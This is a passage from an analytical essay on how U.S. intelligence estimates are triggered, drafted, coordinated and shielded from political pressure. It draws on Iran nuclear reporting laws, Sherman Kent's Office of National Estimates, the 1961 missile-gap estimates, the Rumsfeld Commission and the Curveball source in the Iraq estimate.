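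For some dangers it is better to warn first and review afterwards. Let A be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm that a timely warning would prevent. Warning at once is worthwhile if the probability of the event is greater than A / (A + M). If the probability is 27 per cent, M must be more than about 2.7 times A. An imminent terrorist attack can easily meet this condition, especially when a false alarm leads to a few days of extra policing. A slow change in a weapons programme usually leaves time for a review.

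### Significant change in two Iran laws

In the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, the U.S. Congress required scheduled reports on Iran's nuclear programme and set triggers for ad hoc ones. Congress was preparing for the agreement that Iran reached that July with the United States and five other powers, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. At least every 180 days, the president had to report on Iran's programme and its compliance, including any delay of more than a week in giving inspectors access. At least every 90 days, he had to determine whether he could certify that Iran was fully implementing the agreement.

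The act also set a two-step trigger. The president had 10 days to send Congress any "credible and accurate information" he received about a "potentially significant breach or compliance incident". He then had 30 days, up from 10 in a draft of the bill, to decide whether it was a material breach and, if so, whether Iran had corrected it. Congress would learn of a possible breach before the administration had decided how serious it was.

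The Iran Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. Its text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights* chapter. The Director of National Intelligence had to deliver a first assessment of Iran's nuclear activities within 120 days, and must deliver another every 180 days until the end of 2028. The act specifies the contents in detail, including the amount of uranium in each of five enrichment bands, so each edition should contain figures that can be compared with the next.

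Its trigger is much looser. If the secretary of state determines that there has been a "significant development" in Iran's ability to build or deliver a nuclear weapon, the secretary has 45 days to send Congress an updated diplomatic strategy. The act sets no deadline for making that determination, and without it no update is required. The trigger also does not require a new intelligence assessment.

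Congress later set numerical triggers in a separate law, enacted on 22 December 2023. The Director of National Intelligence must notify Congress within 48 hours of assessing that Iran has produced or possesses uranium enriched above 60 per cent. The same deadline applies if Iran enriches any amount to a purity "5 percent higher" than the last notification indicated, or enriches more than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

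| Law | Scheduled reports | Trigger | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 act | Every 90 and 180 days | "Potentially significant breach or compliance incident" | 10 days, then 30 for a ruling | The president receives credible and accurate information |
| 2022 act | Every 180 days | "Significant development" | 45 days | The secretary of state makes a determination |
| 2023 law | None | Amounts and purity of enriched uranium | 48 hours | The Director of National Intelligence makes an assessment |

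### How officials can avoid a trigger

Vague wording can cover events that nobody foresaw, but it leaves officials a lot of discretion. Under the 2015 act, an administration that wanted to protect the agreement could have decided that a report of a breach was not yet credible, or that the breach was too small to be potentially significant. The scheduled reports limited this discretion because the president still had to list every breach in the next one.

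An administration hostile to the agreement could also use the discretion against it. In October 2017 President Trump declined to certify the agreement, although his secretary of state accepted that Iran was in technical compliance. The administration relied on a clause that required sanctions relief to be "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done.

Precise wording leaves less to argue about, provided that the drafters chose the right quantities. The 2023 law covers enrichment but not warhead design, so Iran could make progress on a weapon without triggering a notification. Iran can also avoid one by stopping enrichment at exactly 60 per cent, which is close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

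The numerical triggers can also be ambiguous. If the last notification gave a purity of 60 per cent, "5 percent higher" could mean 63 per cent or 65. The 10-kilogram trigger specifies neither a purity nor a period. If it refers to the weight of uranium-235 alone, Iran would cross it with 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, or with less than 17 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The same notification could therefore follow from very different developments. The director can meet the requirement with an existing report, which saves work but may give Congress nothing new.

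Officials have also missed the fixed dates for the 180-day assessments. The first was due on 22 April 2023. The published version, ODNI's *Iran's Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act of 2022* (2023), is dated June 2023, and Iran Watch's *2023 Report* (2023) lists it under 10 July.

In a letter on 10 July 2024, Senator Lindsey Graham, who helped write the act, complained that the administration had missed two deadlines that year. He threatened to hold up nominations and withhold money from the director's office until it complied. FDD's *Defying U.S. Law, Biden Administration Fails to Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2024) reported the threat. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, but the published dates support the complaint that the reports were late. The next public assessment, ODNI's *Iran's Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring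 Act of 2022* (2024), came out that month. Iran Watch's *2024 Report* (2024) lists it under 23 July, 13 days after the letter.

The 2023 edition opened with the finding that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. The 2024 edition opened with a "notable increase" in Iranian public statements about nuclear weapons. Graham could point to a missed date, but he could not have shown in the same way that the secretary of state had overlooked a significant development, because an outsider cannot tell whether an official decided that nothing significant had happened or never considered the question.

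A drafter could close much of this gap by using precise wording for some steps and vague wording for others. Reaching a numerical threshold would automatically start a review, with the time limit counted from the day the agency received the information. A broader phrase such as "significant development" would let assessors start a review for unlisted reasons. The assessors would then have to record their decision by a fixed date, even if they found no significant change, and the next scheduled report would list every review and its result.

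## Drafting, staffing and approval

Whether an estimate is scheduled or triggered, someone has to write it and the agencies have to agree on the text. Kent described in detail how the Office of National Estimates did this, and the National Intelligence Council still follows most of the same steps.

### From request to approval

The National Security Council, the State and Defense Departments and the armed services requested estimates, and the office also proposed its own subjects. A committee of the agency heads, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, authorised each estimate.

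The office then wrote terms of reference, a short paper that fixed the estimate's subject, scope and time frame and listed the questions it should answer. Nobody could answer some of these questions yet, but researchers used them to decide where to concentrate and collectors used them to decide what to look for, so embassies and military attachés abroad might receive new instructions. If the requester's purpose was unclear, a senior officer could take the draft terms back and ask. This was most necessary for estimates of how other countries would react to an American action, because the drafters had to know details such as when the action would start.

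In the early 1950s, agency representatives argued at length over the terms of reference. Many came from research units and regarded estimating as guesswork. Some objected that an estimate of French prospects in Indochina did not require studies of the ports, railways and telecommunications. The argument continued from one estimate to the next for months, until Bedell Smith raised it with the agency heads. By the end of the decade, the representatives sometimes approved the terms in a few minutes.

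Each agency next sent a written contribution on its own subject, such as politics from the State Department and ground forces from the Army. An agency could not stop the estimate by sending nothing. During the 1950s State's intelligence bureau supplied most of the non-military material, but the Kennedy administration cut the bureau's staff drastically. The agencies had also tired of writing long papers and seeing only fragments of them in the finished estimate. The office began to accept an afternoon's discussion in place of a paper, except on subjects such as weapons, science and economics, and relied more on analysts elsewhere in the CIA. This saved days or weeks of writing, but more of the groundwork then came from the Director's own agency.

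A regional staff in the office wrote the draft under the supervision of one member of the Board of National Estimates. The drafters kept it short, put the conclusions first, and left out facts that did not support an important argument. The full Board revised the draft and sent it to the agencies.

In the next stage, coordination, the agencies' representatives and the Board went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Kent recalled that the best representatives brought replacement wording for every passage they disliked, and that some said a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not explain why. A representative who failed to persuade the chairman could register a tentative dissent.

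Before the final meeting, the Board sent the Director a memo on the disagreements it had not resolved. The agency heads met with him on a midweek morning, confirmed or dropped their dissents, and approved the estimate.

The agency heads could not outvote the Director of Central Intelligence, because the estimate was legally his, but he could not force them to concur. In February 1956 they all disagreed with the Director, Allen Dulles, about how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. They expected a very strong and united reaction. Dulles thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst of it if the shipment was moderate and largely defensive. A Director could not dissent from his own estimate, and Dulles did not want to put everyone else's dissent in a footnote, so he had the text give the majority's view in one paragraph and his own in the next.

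The later procedure, as the Congressional Research Service described it in 2011, follows the same sequence. The National Intelligence Council circulates the terms of reference, the agencies review the draft, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence approve it. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. The main difference is that the Council usually assigns the draft to analysts who work for one of the agencies.

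### When time is short

In Kent's time, estimates usually took six to eight weeks, but the large ones on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. For one early estimate, a committee of economic specialists took a year to collect material from more than 20 departments and agencies.

In an emergency, the office left out steps according to how much time it had:

| Time available | Terms of reference | Agency contributions | Review by representatives | Approval by agency heads |
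|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six to eight weeks or more | Yes | Written or oral | Yes | Yes |
| Less, but enough for some preparation | Issued quickly | Oral, if possible | Yes | Yes |
| Very little | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One evening (Suez, 1956) | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the writing and the approval were essential. The office tried hard to keep the review by representatives, because that was where opposing views became clear enough to print. A hurried paper that skipped this review could be vague about who disagreed and why.

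The office first gave up terms of reference and contributions, which were both useful. Without terms of reference, drafters are more likely to answer the wrong question, and without contributions they must rely on what they and their immediate colleagues already know. Skipping these steps mattered little on the night of the Suez estimate, because the question was narrow, the main new evidence was a pair of Soviet notes, and the drafters had studied Soviet behaviour for years. It matters much more when the subject is broad or the last full study is old, as it was when the agencies wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate in four weeks.

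### Whether agreement weakens a judgement

John McLaughlin, who was in charge of the estimates as deputy director of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiating the estimates weakened the judgements in them. Kent admitted that chairmen made crisp sentences vaguer to satisfy representatives whose views were close to the text, but he thought that far more estimates gained from coordination than lost by it. Representatives sometimes arrived with an extreme argument that collapsed when experts from other agencies examined the evidence.

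Both men could be right, because reviewers catch mistakes but also tend to soften claims that only one agency has the evidence or confidence to make. Suppose four agencies put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and a fifth puts it at 70. The average is 30 per cent. An official who sees only the average, and would take precautions at 50 per cent, will do nothing and will not know that one agency's estimate was above that threshold.

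A printed dissent gives the official this information. It also lets the main text stay definite, since the drafters do not have to find wording that everyone can accept. Kent also thought that an agency head whose disagreement appeared in the estimate had less reason to take it privately to the White House, as officials had done in the 1940s.

But many of the dissents Kent saw matched the interests of the agency that wrote them. When the Air Force wanted money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it objected to any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one. In the late 1950s, when it favoured a large American force of heavy jet bombers, it predicted a large Soviet one. The office expected only modest growth, and the Soviet Union never built the large force. Naval intelligence would not accept even a tentative statement that North Vietnam could move supplies south in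 small boats along the coast, because stopping those boats was the Navy's job.

Kent attributed only part of this to selfishness. Army officers, for example, had spent their careers believing that a strong army kept the country safe, and that belief shaped how they read Soviet intentions. Still, readers have good reason to discount a dissent that would help the dissenting agency's budget, and to give more weight to one that would hurt it.

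Two practices made dissents harder to weigh. An agency could not mention that the others had since adopted a view it had once dissented to support. This avoided quarrels, but it hid part of each agency's record from readers. In one case, a chairman refused to print a dissent of several hundred words in full beside the conclusions, and the agency had to accept a short version there that referred to the longer one. Officials who read only the conclusions would have missed most of the argument.

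The Council has since fixed part of this. By 2007, after criticism of the Iraq estimate, it was displaying disagreements between agencies prominently among the main judgements and explaining the reasons for them. *The National Intelligence Council* (Best, 2011) lists this among several changes the Council made on Congress's recommendation.

Printed dissents restore only part of what consensus drafting removes, because they appear only when an agency disagrees and is willing to put its name to the disagreement. In 1962 no agency head dissented from the Cuban estimate, and McCone, as Director, could not. If the drafters drop a sharp but uncertain idea and no agency cares enough to fight for it, readers will never see it.

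A 2004 review of the Iraq intelligence by senior intelligence officials found that estimates rarely contained new analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service. The drafters were usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate drew on, so they mostly compiled existing judgements and debated the points of disagreement. Better coordination rules cannot do much about this, because the problem comes from the choice of drafters.

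### Who should write the estimates

The Board of National Estimates had between 5 and 12 members, and its professional staff eventually numbered 25 to 30. Its first eight members were four professors, a combat commander, a lawyer and two men experienced in coordinating intelligence. In 23 years they and their successors published more than 1,500 estimates.

Because these people did little else, they could gain years of experience judging evidence and remember what earlier estimates had concluded. They also had no military service or policy department to defend. During the Vietnam War, their estimates of South Vietnam's capabilities tended to be more pessimistic than those of Defense Department analysts, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

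William Colby, the Director who abolished the Board in 1973, thought it had become an ivory tower. By then, many members had spent most of their careers at the CIA and had formed fixed views opposed to the Pentagon's. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had also kept the Board out of some of their most sensitive diplomacy, so its members were judging events without knowing what their own government was doing. Colby complained that to learn about China, he had to either gather separate experts on its politics, economy and armed forces or wait weeks for a study full of generalities.

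His criticism mixes two problems. A board that stops questioning its own views needs new members. But the White House may ignore a board because its answers are unwelcome, and new members will not help if they reach the same conclusions.

Colby appointed 12 National Intelligence Officers to replace the Board. By early 2011 the Council had about 15 of them, plus a chairman and a few other senior staff. The officers are specialists, and some come from universities, think tanks or the diplomatic service. They can borrow drafters who work on the subject every day and know the latest evidence. A small permanent staff could not keep up that level of knowledge across so many countries.

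One drawback is that the Council depends on the agencies whose work it is supposed to compare. A drafter on loan from an agency may find it awkward to criticise the office that will decide on their next promotion. Best notes that officers from outside the intelligence agencies may not understand the limits of the sources, and that officers who spend their days preparing the Director for meetings have little time left for analysis.

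Policy officials sit on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, so its central drafting staff can learn directly what ministers are about to decide, and departments are less likely to ignore a paper they have agreed to. But many of the drafters are on loan and return to their departments after a few years, so the staff loses some of its experience. The committee normally issues one agreed view without dissenting footnotes, so any disagreement can appear only in the wording of the main text.

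Policy officials may also, even unintentionally, steer the committee away from judgements that would embarrass their departments. In 2004 an official inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, recommended that the committee's chairman be demonstrably beyond influence, and therefore probably in a last job before retirement. The United States never fully separated intelligence from policy either. The State Department's intelligence representatives had instructions to consult its policy desks on each draft, and Kent recalled that they sometimes came to meetings as apologists for the department's policy.

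### What protects assessors from the officials they serve

The Office of National Estimates had no statute of its own, so Colby could close it. Congress gave the National Intelligence Council a statutory basis in 1992, so a Director cannot abolish it in the same way. American law also requires intelligence to be independent of political considerations. But under the Council's statute, its members "serve at the pleasure" of the Director, who can remove them without showing that they did anything wrong.

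The Senate does not vote on the Council's members. Best discusses a proposal for the Senate to confirm the chairman, which would let senators check nominees' qualifications and obtain a promise to testify. Opponents feared delays and more partisanship in a job meant to be nonpartisan. Congress can already make an appointment difficult without a vote. In 2009 Charles Freeman, a retired ambassador the Director had chosen as chairman, withdrew after members of Congress criticised him. Confirmation would also give a chairman little protection once in office, since presidents can dismiss most officials the Senate has confirmed.

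The Council's members have therefore relied heavily on custom and on the Director's support. In spring 2025 they lost that support in a dispute over Venezuela.

That March, President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In an assessment dated 7 April, the Council judged that the government probably was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed, and the assessment included the bureau's view that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate.

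A redacted version became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Critics, including senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said she had produced no evidence of bias and had punished the two for a judgement that undercut the president's legal case. Gabbard's office also said the Council would move from CIA headquarters to her own headquarters.

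The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove it, and the government never published evidence that would let outsiders test the allegation. The law does not require reasons for a removal, so Gabbard did not have to give any. Requiring her to give the intelligence committees written reasons would not have stopped her, but it would have put specific claims on record for them to examine.

A single dismissal can also affect people who keep their jobs. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff that staying silent is the only way to keep their jobs. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, has a personal stake, since she says the administration fired her from the National Security Council for being transgender. But two former officials and a current one gave Reuters a similar account in November 2026, saying that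 some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. The officials did not say which subjects those assessments would have covered, and outsiders cannot tell how many went unwritten.

### Cuts and the break with the CIA

Gabbard also planned to cut her office from 2,000 people to around 1,300, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. She left in June 2026, and Trump told her temporary replacement, the housing finance official Bill Pulte, to make further cuts. Within days, Pulte fired six of Gabbard's political appointees and sent 45 career officers back to the agencies that had lent them (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political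 appointees*). On 28 July he announced a 30 per cent staff reduction, hours before a vote on Jay Clayton, Trump's choice for permanent director (DiMolfetta (2026), *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

Supporters saw the cuts as overdue. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the office had grown far beyond its original mandate and should return many of its borrowed staff. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, accepted that some reductions could be responsible but warned large ones would endanger the office's work. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, made the broader criticism that Pulte's appointment suggested the office was taking on a more political function.

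Sending analysts back to their own agencies leaves fewer people whose job is to compare the agencies' views, though the analysts can still apply their expertise in writing for those agencies. It also shows how easily a Director can shrink a staff made up of people on loan.

The agencies can withdraw their help too. Two US officials told Reuters that the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the Council during a feud with Gabbard's office. The feud began when her office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. The CIA denied withdrawing and said it "participates fully" in the Council's process. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because RadarOnline's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026) summarised Reuters as finding that the agency still shared intelligence with the Council and contributed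 to some reports.

Kent's office could finish an estimate when an agency failed to contribute, because it had its own drafters and could draw on the CIA's analysts. The Council has far fewer resources to draw on if the CIA does not contribute. Two people familiar with its work told Reuters that its production had slowed, while an official in the Director's office said that it remained close to historical levels. Five current and former officials said that none of the Council's recent assessments had focused on the war with Iran. Both this and the official's claim could be true, because the Council could maintain its usual output by writing about other subjects.

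## How access to sources shapes an estimate

When an agency withdraws from an estimate, the remaining assessors may lose its information as well as its drafters. Access means what assessors are allowed and able to see. They may lack evidence because nobody has collected it or because another office holds it and does not share it. An office may also pass on a report without mentioning doubts about its source. American estimates of Soviet missiles, North Korean missiles and Iraqi weapons each suffered mainly from one of these three problems.

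### Counting Soviet missiles in 1961

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but these flights ended in May 1960, when air defences shot one down. The secret Corona satellite programme returned its first film that August, but most of its missions over the next ten months failed.

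On 7 June 1961 the agencies approved CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational ICBM launchers. The agencies had good data from the test range at Tyuratam, where they had counted about 35 generally successful launches since August 1957, but they had not confirmed a launch site anywhere else.

The drafters thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four "site-complexes", groups of launchers that shared a support base. They believed a typical complex had four or six launchers, so the evidence supported 8 to 24 launchers. They then raised the number of complexes to 10 to 15, to allow for those they had probably missed. They acknowledged that this step rested on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgement about how much they had failed to detect. They therefore had only weak evidence or none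 for about three-quarters of the launchers in their estimate.

The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department all refused to endorse the figure, and each side used its own assumptions in place of the missing information.

The Army and Navy based their estimate of "a few" launchers on the missile's design. The missile weighed up to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, used fuel that could not be stored in it, and depended on railways. They believed that US intelligence would have noticed any large programme to build launchers for such a missile, so they took the lack of confirmed sites as a sign that there were few.

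The Air Force based its estimate of at least 120 launchers on Soviet aims and secrecy. It believed that Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority over the United States, and that analysts with such poor coverage could expect to find only a small part of the programme. It was also considering about 20 more suspected areas, and argued that if some proved false, others would undoubtedly replace them. This made it hard for any failed search to lower the estimate.

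The State Department's intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders would hurry to build several hundred launchers before the United States had many missiles in protected sites. He put the probable force at 75 to 125, but wanted the estimate to also include the largest force the evidence could not rule out, which he put at 200. Without that figure, he argued, officials could not tell whether it was safe to ignore numbers well above the probable range.

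Like many of the dissents Kent described, these assumptions suited some of the agencies that made them. But the evidence was also too thin to show which assumption was wrong.

Whether a failed search means anything depends on how much ground the searchers covered. Suppose that analysts have good coverage of a share c of the likely areas, that n complexes are scattered at random, and that analysts always recognise a complex in a covered area. The probability that they find none is

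(1 − c)^n

With 5 per cent coverage, a search would find nothing 54 per cent of the time if there were 12 complexes and 86 per cent of the time if there were three, so a failed search would hardly help to choose between the two. With 50 per cent coverage, those probabilities would be about 0.02 per cent and 12.5 per cent, and finding nothing would favour the smaller force by about 500 to 1. The June estimate described the coverage of the best areas only as "partial", so the Army and the Air Force could read the same failed search in opposite ways.

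More satellites returned film that summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the ICBM force was small. On 6 September General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, sent the White House a memorandum that he had not had time to coordinate with the other agencies. In the memorandum, *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*, Cabell (1961) wrote that the figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high".

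The agencies approved a new estimate on 21 September, since published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. The list included Plesetsk, in the north-west, but not Polyarnyy Ural, although the June drafters had believed both were operational.

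The table shows how the estimates for mid-1961 fell. The figures from 1960 come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Agency | Forecast made in 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department | – | 75–125 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |

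Historians now usually say the Soviets had four launchers at Plesetsk, plus one or two at the test range that they could have used in an emergency. The Army and Navy's estimate in June was the closest, although they doubted that Plesetsk was operational.

Both before and after the photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. In June they based this figure on sightings of missiles and equipment and on shipments of liquid oxygen, and in September they could be more confident in it. They had thought that these missiles belonged to mobile units, but the new evidence showed that most or all of them used fixed sites.

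The June 1961 drafters could have kept the judgement of 50 to 100 launchers and still shown readers how fragile it was. Drafters who lack access to some sources should state how much of their estimate the evidence directly supports, how much they have added for what they cannot see, and what share of the likely places they have searched. The June estimate would then have shown a figure of 8 to 24 launchers next to the official one.

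### The 1995 missile estimate and the Rumsfeld Commission

By the mid-1990s, Congress was debating whether to build a national defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. In November 1995 the intelligence agencies completed NIE 95-19, released in 2024 as CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995). The agencies judged that within 15 years no country outside the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. They also expected to detect any home-grown long-range missile programme many years before deployment.

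Some members of Congress who favoured missile defence accused the agencies of shaping the estimate to suit the Clinton administration. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the drafters had worded the main judgement as if it were completely certain, despite the gaps in intelligence they had noted (GAO 1996).

Congress also required an outside review. A panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reported its findings in CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996). The panel found no political interference. It criticized the drafters for working in haste after months of delay, paying too little attention to ship-launched missiles, and failing to ask what would happen if an adversary took an unexpected approach. But it thought the technical case against a home-grown ICBM before 2010 was even stronger than the estimate had shown. China,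 for example, had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs.

Congress then created another commission, which had nine members and was chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former and future defence secretary. The Rumsfeld Commission published its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* in July 1998. The members unanimously concluded that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, could fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to do so. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

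The commissioners had unusually wide access. American agencies keep their most sensitive information in compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it. An analyst studying Iran's rocket engines, for instance, might not be cleared for an operation that watches a Russian supplier. The commissioners could compare material from many compartments, which could matter a lot when assessing a missile programme that depended on secret foreign help.

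However, the Commission wrote that its disagreement with the agencies came "primarily" from its method. The published summary left out the classified evidence in the 307-page report, so the public could not check how many of the judgements also depended on wider access to sources. Readers can more easily see how the Commission's question and assumptions differed from the agencies'.

| | 1995 estimate | Rumsfeld Commission |
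|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | November 1995 | The day a country decides to build the missile |
| Main milestone | A missile ready for use | A first flight |
| Territory in the main judgement | 48 states and Canada | All 50 states |
| Foreign help | A "wild card" | Widespread and often the preferred route |
| Starting point for the analysis | What a programme is known to have achieved | What it still has to do, and ways to do it |

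The two conclusions are more compatible than they appear. The chance of a new ICBM by 2010 depends on how likely a country is to decide to build one by 2005 and how likely it is then to succeed within five years. If the first chance were 30 per cent and the second 40 per cent, the chance of an ICBM by 2010 would be 12 per cent. The agencies could reasonably call that unlikely, and the Commission could reasonably warn that a missile might appear five years after a decision nobody had noticed.

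The 1995 drafters had made a similar conditional forecast themselves, that India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM in as little as five years if they wanted one. They also wrote that North Korea's Taepo Dong 2 missile might be operational as early as 2000 and able to reach parts of Alaska. But their main judgement left out Alaska and Hawaii, an omission that the Gates panel called foolish.

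A real disagreement remained over how much foreign help could speed up a programme, and how much of that progress the agencies would see. The Commission pointed out that the agencies had expected North Korea to test its medium-range No Dong missile several times before deploying it. North Korea appeared to have deployed it after a single successful flight, long before the US government realised it had. According to the Commission, assessments that focused narrowly on known facts had lagged behind important programmes by two to eight years, and had missed some completely. This supports the Commission's method, but the No Dong, a single-stage missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres, is much easier to build than an ICBM.

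On 24 August 1998 General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a senator that the chiefs still expected the agencies to give the necessary warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. One week later, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong 1 to try to put a satellite into orbit.

Each side could find support in the launch. The 1995 drafters had described the Taepo Dong 1, and some of them thought a test could come at any time. But they had expected two stages, and the third surprised the agencies. North Korea had shown that it could attempt something essential for a long-range missile without American analysts knowing. The satellite did not reach orbit, however, and a weapon would also have needed a warhead that could survive re-entry.

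The next full estimate, in 1999, moved towards the Commission's view. In its unclassified summary, available from Iran Watch as *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, the agencies said they had taken the Commission's recommendations into account. They now expected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran and possibly one from Iraq. In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, objected that the agencies had made the threat look closer by counting it from the first flight test instead of from the date a missile was ready for use. Thielmann also complained that they gave more prominence to what could happen than to what was likely.

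Five years after the Commission's report, Thielmann noted that none of the countries that worried the Commission had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. The Taepo Dong 2 failed less than a minute into its first flight in 2006. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 and first tested an ICBM in July 2017. Iran has launched satellites since 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by 2015, and Iraq never came close to testing one.

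The main judgement of the 1995 estimate therefore held for the 15 years it covered, at least for the hostile countries that worried Congress. The estimate was even too pessimistic about the Taepo Dong 2. The Commission's five-year figure is harder to judge because outsiders do not know when North Korea decided to build an ICBM. But the Commission had written that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles that could directly threaten the United States, so many readers understandably expected such a missile by about 2003.

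The Commission still has defenders. The Lexington Institute, a think tank with defence industry funding, published *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions*. Some outside specialists traced the 2017 missile's engine to a Soviet design, which would support the Commission's emphasis on foreign help. The Commission was right that surprises were likely, but its timetable was a poor guide to when an ICBM would appear.

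Wider access probably explains only part of the shorter warning time. Anyone comparing two assessments should first check that both measure the time to the same event from the same starting date. But the case for sharing compartmented information does not depend on which side was right. At least one person working on an estimate should be cleared to see every relevant compartment and able to tell the other drafters when their draft conflicts with something they cannot read.

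### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate is a worse failure because some officials' doubts about an important source never reached the people who relied on him. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme since 1991. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, described these findings in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). It concluded that almost the only thing the agencies had got right was that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond United Nations limits.

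The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Much of this confidence came from reports that Iraq had built mobile factories to make them. The main source was an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. German intelligence questioned him and sent its reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed about 100 of them in 2000 and 2001. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers interview him.

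Most analysts who read Curveball's reports did not know how little anyone had done to check his reliability. The Defense Intelligence Agency saw its job as passing on the reports from German intelligence, and had not tried to establish whether he was reliable. The one American official known to have met him before the war, a doctor working for the Defense Department, had doubts about him, partly because he seemed to have a hangover. In autumn 2002 a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA officer in Washington that Curveball might be making things up. CIA officials later disagreed about who had received the warning, and George Tenet, the agency's director, said he had not.

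The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in its July 2004 report on the prewar intelligence that the agencies had withheld important information about Curveball's reliability from many analysts who needed it.

Analysts also overestimated how well other sources supported his story. The agencies cited three more human sources on the mobile factories. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them, an Iraqi defector, was a fabricator. But it had not withdrawn the defector's original report, and his claim still went into the October estimate.

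Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the factories exist, and that each honest, independent report is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not. Four such reports would raise the probability to almost 99 per cent. If only one of the four contains real information, the probability is 75 per cent. If that report comes from a fabricator who would have told the same story either way, the probability returns to 50 per cent. An analyst who sees the four reports but not the doubts about them cannot tell which of these figures to use.

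Dissents could not correct this mistake either, because very few people knew enough about Curveball to dispute his claims. The estimate did include objections on nuclear questions, because the experts who raised them could examine the evidence themselves. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's specialists thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for rockets, not for enriching uranium.

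### How much the deadline mattered

The agencies wrote the Iraq estimate so quickly that they had almost no time to trace old reports to their sources or question the Germans closely. With more time, they might have found the warning about the defector, which was already in the files.

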